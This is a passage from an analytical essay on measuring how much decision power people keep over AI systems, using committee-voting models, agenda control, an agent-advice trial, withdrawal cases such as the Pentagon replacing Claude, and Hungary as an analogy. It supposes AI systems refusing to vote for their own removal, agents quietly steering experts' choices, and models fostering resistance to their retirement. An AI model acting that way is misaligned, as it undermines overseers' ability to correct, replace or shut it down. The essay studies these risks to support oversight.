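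Legislators could reduce this ambiguity by authorizing the use of an AI system only for a fixed term. If a benefits agency needed a new vote every three years to keep its system, someone would have to make the case for it each time, and the votes would regularly record how many representatives were willing to give it up. That record would become less useful if renewal became a formality.

### Self-interest and fair judgement

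People may also resist a shutdown because the system is worth keeping. Hospitals, for example, would rightly fight a proposal to switch off their electricity. A measure of how strongly people resist cannot distinguish such cases from those in which a few people protect their profits at everyone else's expense.

Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. Suppose that switching off an AI system would cost 1,000 people £20,000 each, or £20 million in total. It would also spare 10 million people wrongly refused claims worth an average of £5 per person, or £50 million in total. Switching it off would do more good than harm, but the 1,000 would campaign hard and most of the 10 million would not campaign at all. If the benefit were only £1 per person, or £10 million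 in total, keeping the system would be the better choice, but the campaign would look the same.

Telling these cases apart requires checking the defenders' claims. Many defenders of GPT-4o described its successors as cold and robotic. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested this by measuring how different OpenAI models behaved, and concluded that a loss of empathy was not the difference. That weakens one of the defenders' arguments, but people may still have preferred GPT-4o for something the study did not measure, such as its humour.

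A system can also shape its users' judgement. The same paper cites a researcher's warning that a model designed to be emotionally responsive can lead people to oppose its retirement. If so, asking current users whether they want to keep the model would be an unfair test of its worth. A better test would be to ask people who used GPT-4o heavily until February 2026 whether they still wanted it back six months later. If most no longer did, their resistance probably came more from the discomfort of changing than from a lasting loss.

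## How much human decision power remains

People's willingness to vote to withdraw an AI system matters only while their votes are enough to do it. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), published by the American research organisation RAND, proposes a way to measure how much of that power people still have. The model applies to any group that makes decisions together, such as a board or a parliament.

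It draws on social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups decide. A coalition is decisive if, for any two options, the whole group chooses the one that all the coalition's members prefer, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if it would stop being decisive after losing any one member. In a committee of five that decides by majority, any three members form a minimal decisive coalition. Any four are also decisive, but not minimal, because they would still have a majority after losing one member.

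Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics: how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who is in them.

### Adding AI seats to a committee

Suppose an insurer's claims committee has five human members and starts adding seats for AI systems. A motion needs more than half of all the votes, so a tie fails. With k AI seats, the committee has n = 5 + k members. If a motion needs q votes to pass, a minimal coalition is any group of exactly q members. There are C(n, q) ways to choose such a group from the whole committee, and C(5, q) of these groups contain only people.

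| AI seats | Votes needed | Minimal coalitions | All-human ones | Spare human votes | Minimal coalitions if the AI seats always vote together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| 1 | 4 | 15 | 5 | 1 | 15 |
| 2 | 4 | 35 | 5 | 1 | 15 |
| 3 | 5 | 56 | 1 | 0 | 11 |
| 4 | 5 | 126 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| 5 | 6 | 210 | 0 | −1 | 5 |
| 6 | 6 | 462 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

Once there are five AI seats, no vote to remove them can pass unless an AI system agrees. Yet the fifth seat looked just like the fourth when the committee added it. The share of minimal coalitions that were all human fell by less than one percentage point, compared with 67 points when the first AI system joined. Anyone monitoring this share would have been most alarmed by the first AI seat and would hardly have noticed the fifth.

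The other two metrics are no better here when read alone. The size of a minimal coalition doubles from three to six, normally a sign that power is more widely shared, while the average number of people in such a coalition stays close to three. The number of spare human votes is a cruder measure, but it falls as the threshold approaches. It also assumes that the people agree. If one of the five always sides with the AI systems, the other four lose the power to remove them once there are three AI seats.

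With five AI seats, people can still block any motion, because the AI systems need at least one human vote. But people can't reverse earlier decisions on their own. With six seats, the AI systems can decide everything without a human vote.

This matters for Moon and Boudreaux's recommendation that policymakers consider a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions in areas such as warfare and critical infrastructure. With five AI seats, the committee would still comply with a rule requiring at least one person in every decisive coalition. Such a rule stops AI systems from acting alone, which may be what matters most for launching a weapon, but it doesn't keep a decision reversible. To preserve reversibility, the committee could let only people vote on whether to keep the AI seats. Three of the five people could then remove those seats, however many there were.

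Shareholders could also replace the committee, and parliament could change the law. The committee's point of no return is therefore society's only if these higher bodies have lost the same power.

### Three ways people lose decision power

Moon and Boudreaux distinguish three routes. In human disenfranchisement, fewer people take part in decisions. If the original committee shrinks from five people to three, a minimal coalition shrinks from three to two but remains entirely human. In AI enfranchisement, AI systems gain a say, as in the example above. AI systems still rarely hold formal seats. In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as the minister for public procurement, but he remained legally responsible for it.

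The remaining route is agenda control, in which AI systems shape the options that people choose between. Suppose three managers are deciding whether clerks should settle all claims (A), clerks should approve what an AI system proposes (B), or the AI system should settle all claims (C). The first manager ranks them A, B, C, the second ranks them B, C, A, and the third, who dislikes mixed arrangements, ranks them C, A, B. Two managers prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

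An AI system that plans the meeting can now get any of the three results by choosing which pair the managers vote on first. If they start with A and B, A wins and then loses to C. If they start with B and C, B wins and then loses to A. If they start with C and A, C wins and then loses to B. The managers still cast every vote, and any two of them still form a majority.

Leaving an option out is even simpler. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls agenda control the subtlest of the three routes, because people would not know about the options that had been removed. The strict definition of a decisive coalition covers this case. If all three managers prefer A but A never reaches them, they are not decisive even together. But an observer can establish this only with a record of what the AI system left out. An office could require such a record and have someone re-examine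 a random sample of the rejected options.

### The end state

In the model's formal end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices, and nobody outside it can affect anything unless its members disagree. Moon and Boudreaux suggest monitoring how far a society is from this state.

The distance to the end state depends on whether the AI systems vote independently. If the six systems sometimes disagree, the committee has 462 minimal coalitions and seems to be moving away from the end state. If all six run on the same model and always vote together, they amount to one member with six votes. The number of minimal coalitions then falls to 1, as the last column of the table shows, and the committee has reached the end state. Anyone applying the metric would therefore need to know how often the systems vote differently, which a list of seats does not show.

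Human institutions can have the same structure. A dictatorship has a single minimal coalition of one person. So does any group that meets the conditions of Arrow's theorem, a result in social choice theory. *Fuzzy Arrovian Theorems when preferences are complete* (2021) proves a version of the theorem for preferences that come in degrees. Under those conditions, the overlap of any two decisive coalitions must also be decisive, and in a finite group the overlaps eventually shrink to one member. Majority voting avoids this. In a committee of five, two majorities of three may share only one person, who can't decide alone.

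A jury that must be unanimous also has only one minimal coalition, all twelve jurors, yet each juror has a veto. Distance from the end state therefore measures how concentrated power is, and should be interpreted together with who holds that power.

Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might not recover from an end state controlled by AI. The AI systems would have to choose to give power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be slow and expensive. Only the first follows from the mathematics of voting, and it assumes that the AI systems would refuse. A system that reliably followed its owners' instructions would vote for its own removal if they told it to. In that case the power has passed to the owners, and the metrics should count the system's seat as theirs.

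### Measures for the economy, culture and politics

Most influence over a society comes from outside committees, so Kulveit and colleagues propose broader measures of human influence. For the economy, these include AI's share of GDP and how much AI systems spend without supervision. For culture, they include the share of widely consumed content made by humans, and for politics, the complexity of laws.

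AI's share of GDP may stay small even when AI does most of the work, because AI can be very cheap. Suppose the insurance office pays its last two clerks a total of £80,000 a year, and pays £13,000 a year for an AI system that does the work that ten other clerks used to do. The system does about 83 percent of the work but accounts for 14 percent of the cost.

Unsupervised spending measures control more directly, since it counts money that moves without a person's approval. But the amount is hard to interpret. Computer programs have placed most orders on American stock exchanges for years, within limits that people set. And a firm could reduce its figure to zero by having an employee click "approve" on every purchase.

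The share of content made by people depends on what one counts. If a music site has 900 AI songs that listeners play once each and 100 human songs that they play 91 times each, people made 10 percent of the songs but account for 91 percent of the plays. Plays are the better measure of cultural influence, but they leave out who chose the songs. An AI system that picks the playlist has some agenda control even if people made every song.

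Complex laws may signal that people no longer understand how the state works. But well before language models existed, tax codes were already too long for most taxpayers to read. AI can also explain a difficult law to someone who can't afford a lawyer. Rising complexity would be more worrying if legislators, tested without AI, could no longer say what the bills they had passed would do.

The public website *Tracking AI Influence* collects indicators of AI's influence on the economy, culture and society, alongside news about AI in government and business. This is useful context, but AI's influence can grow without people losing the ability to overrule it. The news selection also partly reflects what journalists find interesting.

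Kulveit and colleagues consider the choice of indicators unfinished. In May 2025 one of them, Raymond Douglas, listed open questions, including how to build a representative set of indicators and how to account for important things that are hard to measure. He also pointed out that governments may have an incentive to reduce human influence, which makes it awkward to rely on them for the figures. People may also improve an indicator without improving what it stands for. For example, if a law required a person to approve 30 percent of claims, people might just click to approve more of them without reviewing them.

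### Influence through advice

According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the decisions that matter. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* with 50 professional analysts, who used an AI coding agent to study data and then made a policy recommendation. Turner describes the task in *AI advice and expert judgment* (2026) as evaluating an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative. The analysts had to decide, for instance, whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar spent.

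Each decision had two defensible options. A coin flip determined which one the agent would favour, and the agent made the best honest case for it. The analysts did not know about the coin flip. On four decisions about how to do the analysis, they chose the agent's option 86 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

One way to express the agent's influence is

I = P(A | agent favours A) − P(A | agent favours B),

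where P(A | …) is the chance that the analyst picks option A. In the trial, I was 0.72. That is what one would see if the agent had settled 72 percent of the decisions and the analysts had settled the other 28 percent independently, agreeing with the agent half the time by luck. Yet each analyst had sole authority. By a count of seats, every decisive coalition in the trial was one human being.

The agent had less direct effect on the final recommendation, where its lean moved the result by 17 percentage points, which could have been chance. But its four earlier leans alone correctly predicted 82 percent of the recommendations to roll out or discontinue the programme, compared with 61 percent for always guessing the more common answer. This analysis was exploratory and needs repeating. If the result holds up, the agent influenced the outcome mainly by shaping the evidence before the analysts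 reached the decision that looked important.

More than half of the analysts rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15 percent mentioned the agent. Interviews would therefore be a poor way to find out who is deciding.

The trial probably overstates how far experts defer when more is at stake. The farms were fictional and both options were reasonable, so an analyst lost little by agreeing with the AI. A persuasive human colleague might have had a similar effect. But a human adviser reaches a few colleagues, while one AI model with a consistent preference could tip thousands of close decisions the same way.

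Similar arrangements are already common in business. The World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026) gives the examples of a recruiter who reviews an AI-generated shortlist and a credit officer who studies a risk score. In December 2023 the European Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score, even though the lender formally decides whether to grant the loan.

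### People who always approve

A clerk who approves everything still counts as a decision-maker if we only count seats or signatures. Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how broad the AI system's authority is.

Review time is the easiest of these indicators to interpret. If a clerk approves 240 claims in an eight-hour day, each claim gets two minutes on average. If reading a file takes ten minutes, the clerk can't be reading them all.

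The override rate is more ambiguous, because an inattentive clerk overrides fewer decisions and so makes an AI system look better, just as a poor AI reviewer does. A fall from 4 to 1 percent could mean that the system makes fewer mistakes or that the clerk has stopped checking three quarters of the files.

An office could separate the two by planting mistakes. If it adds 50 wrong recommendations to a month's work, a careful clerk might catch 45 and an inattentive one 5, whatever the quality of the real recommendations. Airports test X-ray screeners in the same way, adding images of fake weapons to scans of passengers' bags. For judgement calls with no right answer, the office could copy the Anthropic trial, randomly varying which of two acceptable options the system favours and calculating I each year. With 400 independent decisions and results like those in the trial, two standard errors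 would be about 0.07, so a rise in I from 0.5 to 0.7 would be clear.

RAND is developing "agency audits" to assess how each new AI model might affect human decision-making. Planted errors and randomised advice would suit these audits because they measure what people do with their authority. Moon and Boudreaux also want organisations to check whether they could restore human decision-making, which requires keeping people with the expertise to make the decisions.

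### The missing baseline

Judging how much influence people have lost requires some idea of how much they had. Kulveit and colleagues assume that today's societies are fairly well aligned with what people want. The Effective Altruism Forum essay *preconditions of gradual disempowerment* disputes this, citing a 2014 study of 1,779 American policy issues between 1981 and 2002. In that study, the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page concluded that the majority generally loses when it disagrees with economic elites or organised interests.

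In a 2017 reply, the political scientists Branham, Soroka and Wlezien read the same data less bleakly. They found that middle-income and rich Americans had agreed on about nine in ten of these issues, and that the rich got their way only slightly more often when the two groups disagreed. The dispute is about who counts as having influence, so better data alone won't settle it. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that any assessment of human influence involves judging which forms of it matter and whose interests people in power represent. For example, the claims committee could keep its five human members indefinitely while customers have no say in its decisions.

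Boudreaux answers that the trend matters most. Two researchers may disagree about whether voters' influence stood at 70 or 40 on some scale in 2020. If each measures it the same way every year, they can still agree that it has since fallen by ten points, because a constant error cancels out when they compare years.

The error from rubber-stamping grows over time, however. If clerks approve the same number of claims each year but read fewer of them, human approvals stay flat while the clerks' influence declines. Measuring trends therefore resolves the objection about the baseline but not the one about people who always approve, which is why the planted errors are worth the effort. Some questions need no baseline, such as whether the people on a committee have enough votes to remove its AI members.

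A decline in human decision power isn't necessarily bad. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that refusing to hand control to AI that shares people's goals could be a grave mistake. It also suggests leaving much of the work on gradual disempowerment until later, because a gradual change will be easier to understand once it is under way, and people will have powerful AI to help them respond.

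That is a reasonable case for delaying some remedies, but a weak one for delaying measurement. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* warns that people might not detect small losses of control in armed forces until they have already ceded authority. If an army starts recording in 2030 how often its officers overrule AI advice, it can't find out how often they did so in 2026.

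## Testing reversibility by withdrawing a system

A committee may have enough votes to remove an AI system and still be unable to work without it. The most direct way to find out whether it can is a reversal test, in which the system is withdrawn for real or in rehearsal. This tests all the requirements for going back together, including people's patience, whereas counting trained clerks checks only one of them.

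Suppose the insurance office, in its sixth year, switches off its AI system for a working week. About 100 new claims arrive each day, and one clerk can settle 20 a day. The two remaining clerks settle 40 on Monday and 40 on Tuesday. On Wednesday the manager brings back two retired clerks, and the four of them settle 80 a day through Friday. By the end of the week the office has settled 320 of the week's 500 claims, so it has lost 1.8 days of normal work.

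The manager should also record how long output took to recover. Here it reached 80 percent on the third day and never got back to 100. The manager should also record who did the work, because half of the claims settled from Wednesday onwards depended on two retired people who may not be available in five years, and what people used instead of the system. If the clerks drafted their letters with a chatbot on their phones, the office has not gone a week without AI. Someone should also re-examine a sample of the claims, because tired clerks can keep their numbers up by reading less.

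### The June 2026 withdrawal

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of a new model, Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for selected cybersecurity partners. Three days later the US government barred all foreign nationals from using either, after officials learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access to Fable 5 the next day.

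Customers had no warning, so the suspension was a better test than a planned retirement. But it was a mild test, because Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirmed that all its other models would stay available. The Next Web reported that developers went back to those older models or to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and called the step down significant for coding-heavy work.

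*Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a post on a personal website, tracked traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to hundreds of AI models. Anthropic's share fell from 20.7 percent in the week of the release to 17.6 percent in the last week of June, while the share of GLM, a family of Chinese models, rose from zero to 6.7 percent. The post concludes that GLM took the business Anthropic lost.

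These figures are weak evidence of that. A new GLM model came out on 16 June at about a tenth of Fable 5's price, so it would probably have gained users anyway. Anthropic's share was 19.1 percent in the week before Fable 5's release, so about half of the later fall only reversed the rise at launch. Total traffic was also growing quickly, and in the last week of June, with both models switched off, Anthropic's traffic on OpenRouter was about a fifth higher than before it released them. Developers who use a service like OpenRouter have already made it easy to change models, so they are likely to cope better with a withdrawal than most customers.

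The loudest complaints came from people who defend computer systems against attack. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, organised a letter that said the order had taken the best models away from defenders and asked the government to reverse it. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reported more than 40 signatories by Sunday evening, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) soon counted more than a hundred, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google.

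The same letter argued that GPT-5.5, older Claude models and a Chinese model could all reproduce the ability that had alarmed officials. If so, defenders who lost Fable 5 could have done at least that part of their work with another model. Mythos 5 was harder to replace. Stamos told Axios that only the Mythos models could turn a newly found flaw into a complete automated attack, and security teams were using them to find weaknesses before criminals did. Fortune (2026) reported that on 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to what the company called "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers", while Fable 5 stayed off. Mythos 5 may have returned first because these users needed it, but it may equally have been because officials trusted them.

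Nobody had had time to become dependent on either version. *Total Recall*, an analysis by the technology research company Forrester, points out that most businesses had not yet built the models into their products, and says a substantial impact on them is unlikely. When the British MP Alistair Carns complained that a foreign government had switched off a model in use in Britain, the uses he listed were all trials, with researchers studying it, companies testing it and hospitals piloting it. Anthropic objected that the government had recalled a model deployed to "hundreds of millions of people", but a product can reach that many people within three days without any of them needing it. The same order a year later, after firms had rebuilt their work around Fable 5, would have been a much harder test of reversibility.

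### Work during a ban or an outage

Complaints and traffic figures do not measure how much less work people did. Two economists, David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, tried to measure this after Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in the spring of 2023. They used public records from the code-sharing site GitHub to compare the output of programmers in Italy with that of programmers in other European countries. In their first analysis, of about 8,000 people, Italian output fell by around half in the first two working days and then recovered. The use of tools for bypassing internet blocks also rose in Italy, so some of the recovery probably came from people returning to ChatGPT.

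A later analysis of more than 36,000 people cast doubt on the drop. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that less experienced programmers in Italy briefly produced more and better code after the ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. ChatGPT was only four months old at the time, and many programmers may have been spending time on it instead of writing code. The ban is therefore a poor guide to what a similar one would do at the end of 2026, when AI agents write much of the code.

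Ordinary outages provide more cases, though each lasts only a few hours. Cheng, Lin and Zhao studied investors during ChatGPT outages and found that they traded fewer shares, especially in companies with recent news. This is good evidence that investors were using ChatGPT, but they may only have postponed their trades.

To distinguish lost work from delayed work, researchers have to keep measuring after the service returns. Suppose an office normally settles 100 claims an hour, and a three-hour outage cuts the rate to 60. The office falls 120 claims behind. If it then settles 90 more than usual over the next two days, 90 claims were delayed and 30 were lost. Measurements taken only during the outage would not distinguish this office from one that never made up any of the 120.

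### Removing Claude from the Pentagon

The US Department of Defense had used Claude for much longer than anyone had used Fable 5, and had built it into classified systems. Anthropic was one of the few AI companies allowed to work in classified settings (Ma, 2026). In February 2026 the two fell out because Anthropic would not allow its models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February President Trump said he would shut Anthropic out of the federal government, but he gave the Pentagon six months to phase out the company's technology. Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026) reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and barred military contractors from doing business with it.

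The six months already gave a rough estimate of how dependent the government was on the supplier. A government that publicly called a supplier a security risk would presumably have removed it sooner if it thought it could. Events in the first weeks support this reading. *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* (Ticong, 2026) cites reports that American forces used Claude in the war with Iran after the order to drop it. *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that on 17 March the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to start moving those operations to other products.

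Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* quotes a source close to Palantir, a large defence software company, who said that swapping one model for another is simple. The rest of the withdrawal takes longer, because engineers have to disconnect Claude from each program that uses it, security officials have to approve the replacement, and operators have to unlearn habits they formed with the old model.

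*The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (Tech Times, 2026) reported that the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements in June. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, said that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved by 10 September and that he expected the rest to follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Trump's six-month deadline had passed two weeks before 10 September, so the removal was slightly late. All the work on Maven, Palantir's system for analysing battlefield data, had moved months earlier.

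Michael called the transition "great" and said that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude. But he was responsible for the policy, and users' preferences do not show how much work they get done. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much as four hours on government systems. However, the government's general-purpose AI platform offered no way to build agents or connect the AI to an inbox, so the gap does not measure what the military lost by giving up Claude.

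Civilian agencies are a less useful test because a court intervened. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin blocked the order for federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic but left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026). A month later, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation under a different law (Federal Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

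The Pentagon's removal of Claude is good evidence that a large organisation with determined enough leaders can replace a deeply embedded AI supplier in about seven months, even during a war. It provides almost no evidence that the organisation could do without AI, because every system that lost Claude was due to get another model. The customers who lost Fable 5 also moved to other models, as did most GPT-4o users when OpenAI retired that model, so all three cases tested whether one AI product could replace another.

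The distinction matters because dependence on any one model can fall while dependence on AI in general rises. Michael called the Pentagon's earlier reliance on one model a mistake, and the department now buys from several suppliers, so it will cope better than before if Claude or any other model disappears. But with several suppliers competing for the department's business, officers may also hand more work to AI and find it harder to go back to working without it.

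### Rehearsed withdrawals

An organisation can rehearse losing a system before it happens. Forrester advises companies to list every process that relies on a single AI model and to test a fallback model before they need it. This would have helped in June, but a full reversal test also has to have people work without any AI.

According to Park and colleagues, the US Federal Aviation Administration has twice advised that airline pilots should fly by hand more often when their workload is low. The pilots keep the autopilot available and practise when a mistake is easy to correct.

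But flying by hand may not exercise the skills that fade fastest. In the studies that Park and colleagues cite, pilots who relied on automation kept most of their ability to handle the controls but got worse at keeping track of what the aircraft was doing. An examiner who tested only how they handled the controls would have missed this decline. Likewise, an insurance office that tested whether its clerks could still fill in the forms would learn little about whether they could spot a fraudulent claim.

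Banks rehearse failures more formally. British regulators require them to identify their important services, such as payments, and decide in advance how much disruption to each would be intolerable. Banks then have to test whether they could stay within those limits in severe but plausible conditions. Setting the limit first prevents a manager from deciding after a bad result that a three-day delay was acceptable. But a bank can often pass by switching to a second computer centre, and if that centre runs the same AI model, the test doesn't show whether staff could do the work without the model.

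Moon and Boudreaux propose that organisations benchmark their ability to restore human decision-making. For the insurance office, this could use 200 old claims whose correct outcomes are known. Each spring, staff would settle as many as they could in one day without AI. If they got 90 right in the first year and 50 in the third, the manager would know that the office was losing its ability to settle claims without AI, even if its ordinary results had improved. The claims would have to be equally hard each year, and staff shouldn't know in advance which ones they'll get.

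Moon and Boudreaux think an organisation must preserve knowledgeable staff, institutional knowledge and the arrangements through which people deliberate. The office should therefore include some disputed claims in the test, and check that someone still has the authority to settle them and that the appeals panel can still meet.

A partial withdrawal takes less work than a full one. The office could give its clerks a random 5 of the 100 claims that arrive each day, to keep a steady record of their accuracy and speed. But two clerks can easily settle five claims, so this tests their skill but not whether the office has enough clerks. To test staffing as well, the office would occasionally need to give them all 100 claims for a day.

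### Practice and outages in a simulation

Regular withdrawals might also preserve the skills they test. Park and colleagues explored this in their model of practice and forgetting. They set the AI's capability at 0.9, where 1 is full human mastery, and required the simulated people to do some of their tasks without it.

| Tasks people had to do without AI | Average skill at the end |
|---|---|
| None | 0.159 |
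| 10 percent | 0.218 |
| 20 percent | 0.305 |
| 30 percent | 0.418 |
| 40 percent | 0.528 |

Doing one task in five unaided, or one day's work a week, nearly doubled people's final level of skill, but from a very low level, and they still ended with less than a third of full mastery. They passed 0.5, which the paper treats as the threshold for resilience, only when they did 40 percent of the work unaided.

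Random outages had a similar effect. Average skill ended at 0.127 without outages and at 0.346 when the AI was unavailable a quarter of the time. The practice simulations included outages in 5 percent of the time steps, which is why they start from 0.159. Park and colleagues conclude that a perfectly reliable AI would leave people most vulnerable in the long run, and they recommend "fire drills" for working without it.

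These results come from equations, not observations of people, and follow largely from the assumption that an outage makes people practise. However, developers whose model disappeared in June switched to another one, and some users got around the block during the Italian ban. Other people may simply wait. Outages would build skill only where the work can't be postponed and no other AI is available, which is also where they do the most harm. Planned practice is more likely to work because the organisation can choose the day and make sure people do the task.

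The paper may also underestimate how much output is lost to practice. It estimates that a weekly day without AI reduces productivity on that day by about 20 percent. On its own scale, however, people with a skill of 0.305 would be replacing an AI with a capability of 0.9. If output is proportional to capability, they would produce only about a third as much. An organisation that started practising while its staff were still skilled would lose far less output each time, which is a good reason to start early.

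### Why full tests are rare

Fully withdrawing a system is most disruptive where people depend on it most, so the organisations that most need the test have the strongest reason to avoid it.

A test can also hurt people who never agreed to take part, such as patients whose doctors lose an AI system that helps them find tumours. A safer method is to let the doctors record their own judgement first and then show them the AI's findings before anyone decides on treatment. This measures the doctors' skill without depriving patients of the AI's help. It takes extra time, though, and doctors may be less careful when they know the AI will check their work.

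Shorter tests do less harm but can hide more problems, because staff can get through one day by working late and postponing difficult tasks, but not three months. A test soon after adoption can be just as misleading if skills fade slowly. Park and colleagues estimated a forgetting rate for pilots, though from thin evidence. At that rate, people who delegated everything would lose about 2 percent of their skill in the first year but 38 percent in twenty years. An organisation that passed the test in the first year would therefore learn almost nothing about whether it would pass in the twentieth, and would need to repeat the test every few years.

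Voluntary tests also overstate how many organizations could cope without AI, because those that could are more likely to volunteer. Suppose that 50 of 100 insurers could manage a week without AI and 50 could not. If 40 of the first group volunteer for a test but only 5 of the second do, then 40 of the 45 volunteers pass. A regulator who saw only those results would estimate that 89 percent of insurers could cope, when the true share is 50 percent.

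The refusals contain much of the missing information. In this example, 45 of the 55 insurers that refused, or 82 percent, could not have coped. The other ten may have refused because a test is expensive and disruptive even for a firm that would pass. If the regulator paid the costs and 48 of the 50 capable insurers then volunteered, the share of refusers that could not cope would rise to 96 percent. So a refusal is more informative when the test is cheap and safe. A hospital that refuses to switch off a life-saving AI system for a week may be protecting its patients. If it also refuses to let its doctors record their own judgement before seeing the AI's, it is harder to believe that they could manage without the system.

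## Past judgements of irreversibility and the cost of false alarms

When nobody will run a reversal test, people have to rely on someone's judgement of whether a change can be reversed. Scholars made many such judgements about Hungary, which Viktor Orbán governed for sixteen years. They disagreed about whether voters could still remove him, until an election in April 2026 settled the question.

### Hungary before the 2026 election

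Orbán's party, Fidesz, won 53 percent of the vote in 2010 and 68 percent of the seats in parliament, more than the two thirds needed to amend the constitution. *How Viktor Orbán Wins* (Scheppele, 2022) describes how Fidesz then redrew the voting districts in its own favour, abolished the second round of voting and took control of most of the media. Fidesz also introduced "winner compensation", which lets a party that wins a district count its surplus votes there again towards its national list. If its candidate wins by 400 votes to 200, the party can count 199 votes again, because the candidate needed only 201 to win.

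After Orbán won his fourth consecutive election in 2022, Scheppele concluded that he could "remain in power indefinitely" as long as he controlled the election rules, and that an economic crash might be the only end to his rule that he could not prevent. Nederland Rechtsstaat's *Hungary 2022* called the country the EU's only full-blown autocracy and placed it among countries where the election result is settled before election day.

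Others were less certain. *Can they ever win?* (Bojar, Gáspár and Róna, 2022) argued that Orbán was "not invincible", because voters had already removed ruling parties with deeper roots in society. Mexico's ruling party had lost in 2000 after 71 years in power, and Malaysia's in 2018. *Regimes of Cheating and the (A)morality of Illiberalism*, also written before the 2026 election, pointed out that there was no proof Orbán would refuse to accept defeat.

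On 12 April 2026 Orbán lost to Péter Magyar's Tisza party and conceded. Tisza won 55.3 percent of the vote and 141 of the 199 seats, according to *Breaking the Spell* (2026), a review by the campaign group D-Hub. *How Viktor Orbán Loses* (Scheppele, 2026) explains that the electoral rules had a tipping point, because any party that won enough of the countryside would collect the bonus seats. Magyar had spent most of two years campaigning there. Purely proportional rules would have given Tisza about 110 seats, 23 short of two thirds. The rules that had kept Orbán in power therefore gave Magyar a majority large enough to dismantle Orbán's system.

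The pessimists had described the obstacles accurately. In 2022 Scheppele noted that Hungary's conservatives had no serious centre-right alternative to Fidesz and would not vote for a coalition that included the left. Magyar, a conservative who had belonged to Fidesz for twenty years, gave them that alternative. The pessimists had wrongly treated the failure of every previous strategy as evidence that none would work.

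The defeat refutes the claim that Orbán could not lose, but a single election is weak evidence of how likely he was to lose. If one analyst had given the opposition a 5 percent chance and another had given it 30 percent, the result would favour the second analyst by only six to one. Kapelner (2026), in *Was Hungary a Democracy All Along?*, adds that the defeat is compatible with all three of the usual descriptions of Orbán's Hungary, as an illiberal democracy, an autocracy that held elections, or something in between.

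The organisations that rate democracies also disagreed about Hungary in 2022. V-Dem classed it as an electoral autocracy, Freedom House as a hybrid regime, and the Economist Intelligence Unit as a flawed democracy. None of these ratings estimates whether voters could still remove the government. They are closer to H, the influence people have now, than to Q, the chance that they keep it or win it back. Hungary's H had fallen far, but many observers seem to have underestimated its Q.

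### What has been hard to undo

Carothers (2026) writes in *How Is Hungary's New Government Doing?* that Fidesz designed its system to outlast its time in office. The new government quickly closed an office that Fidesz had used to intimidate campaign groups and charities. It also set up an agency to recover stolen public assets, but Carothers expects the recovery to take a long time, partly because Fidesz had legalized much of its corruption.

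Officials loyal to Orbán were another obstacle. In *Orbán Is Gone, but His State Machine Remains*, Szelényi (2026) argued in June that Magyar had to reverse the damage quickly, prevent a populist comeback and respect constitutional norms, all at the same time. These aims soon conflicted. Magyar had repeatedly called on President Tamás Sulyok, an Orbán ally, to resign. ABC News' *Hungary passes constitutional amendment to remove Orbán-era president* (2026) reported in July that parliament had changed the constitution to remove him. Sulyok signed the amendment within a week, and The Straits Times' *Hungary’s Orban-allied president signs law change ending his term in office* (2026) reported concern that it would damage the rule of law. By the end of November the head of the Constitutional Court had also left office, according to Global Rift's *Can Hungary Undo Orbánism Without Copying It?* (2026).

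Voting Orbán out took 100 seats, and undoing his system took 133. With 120 seats, Tisza could have formed a government but could not have removed the president or changed the constitution. An observer in 2022 should therefore have asked separately whether Orbán could be voted out and whether his system could be undone.

Even 141 seats do not restore the earlier arrangement, or one as good. A party that can end a president's term by itself faces few of the limits on governments before 2010. D-Hub reports that Tisza has promised a new constitution and a referendum, but asks whether it will also reform election rules that now favour it.

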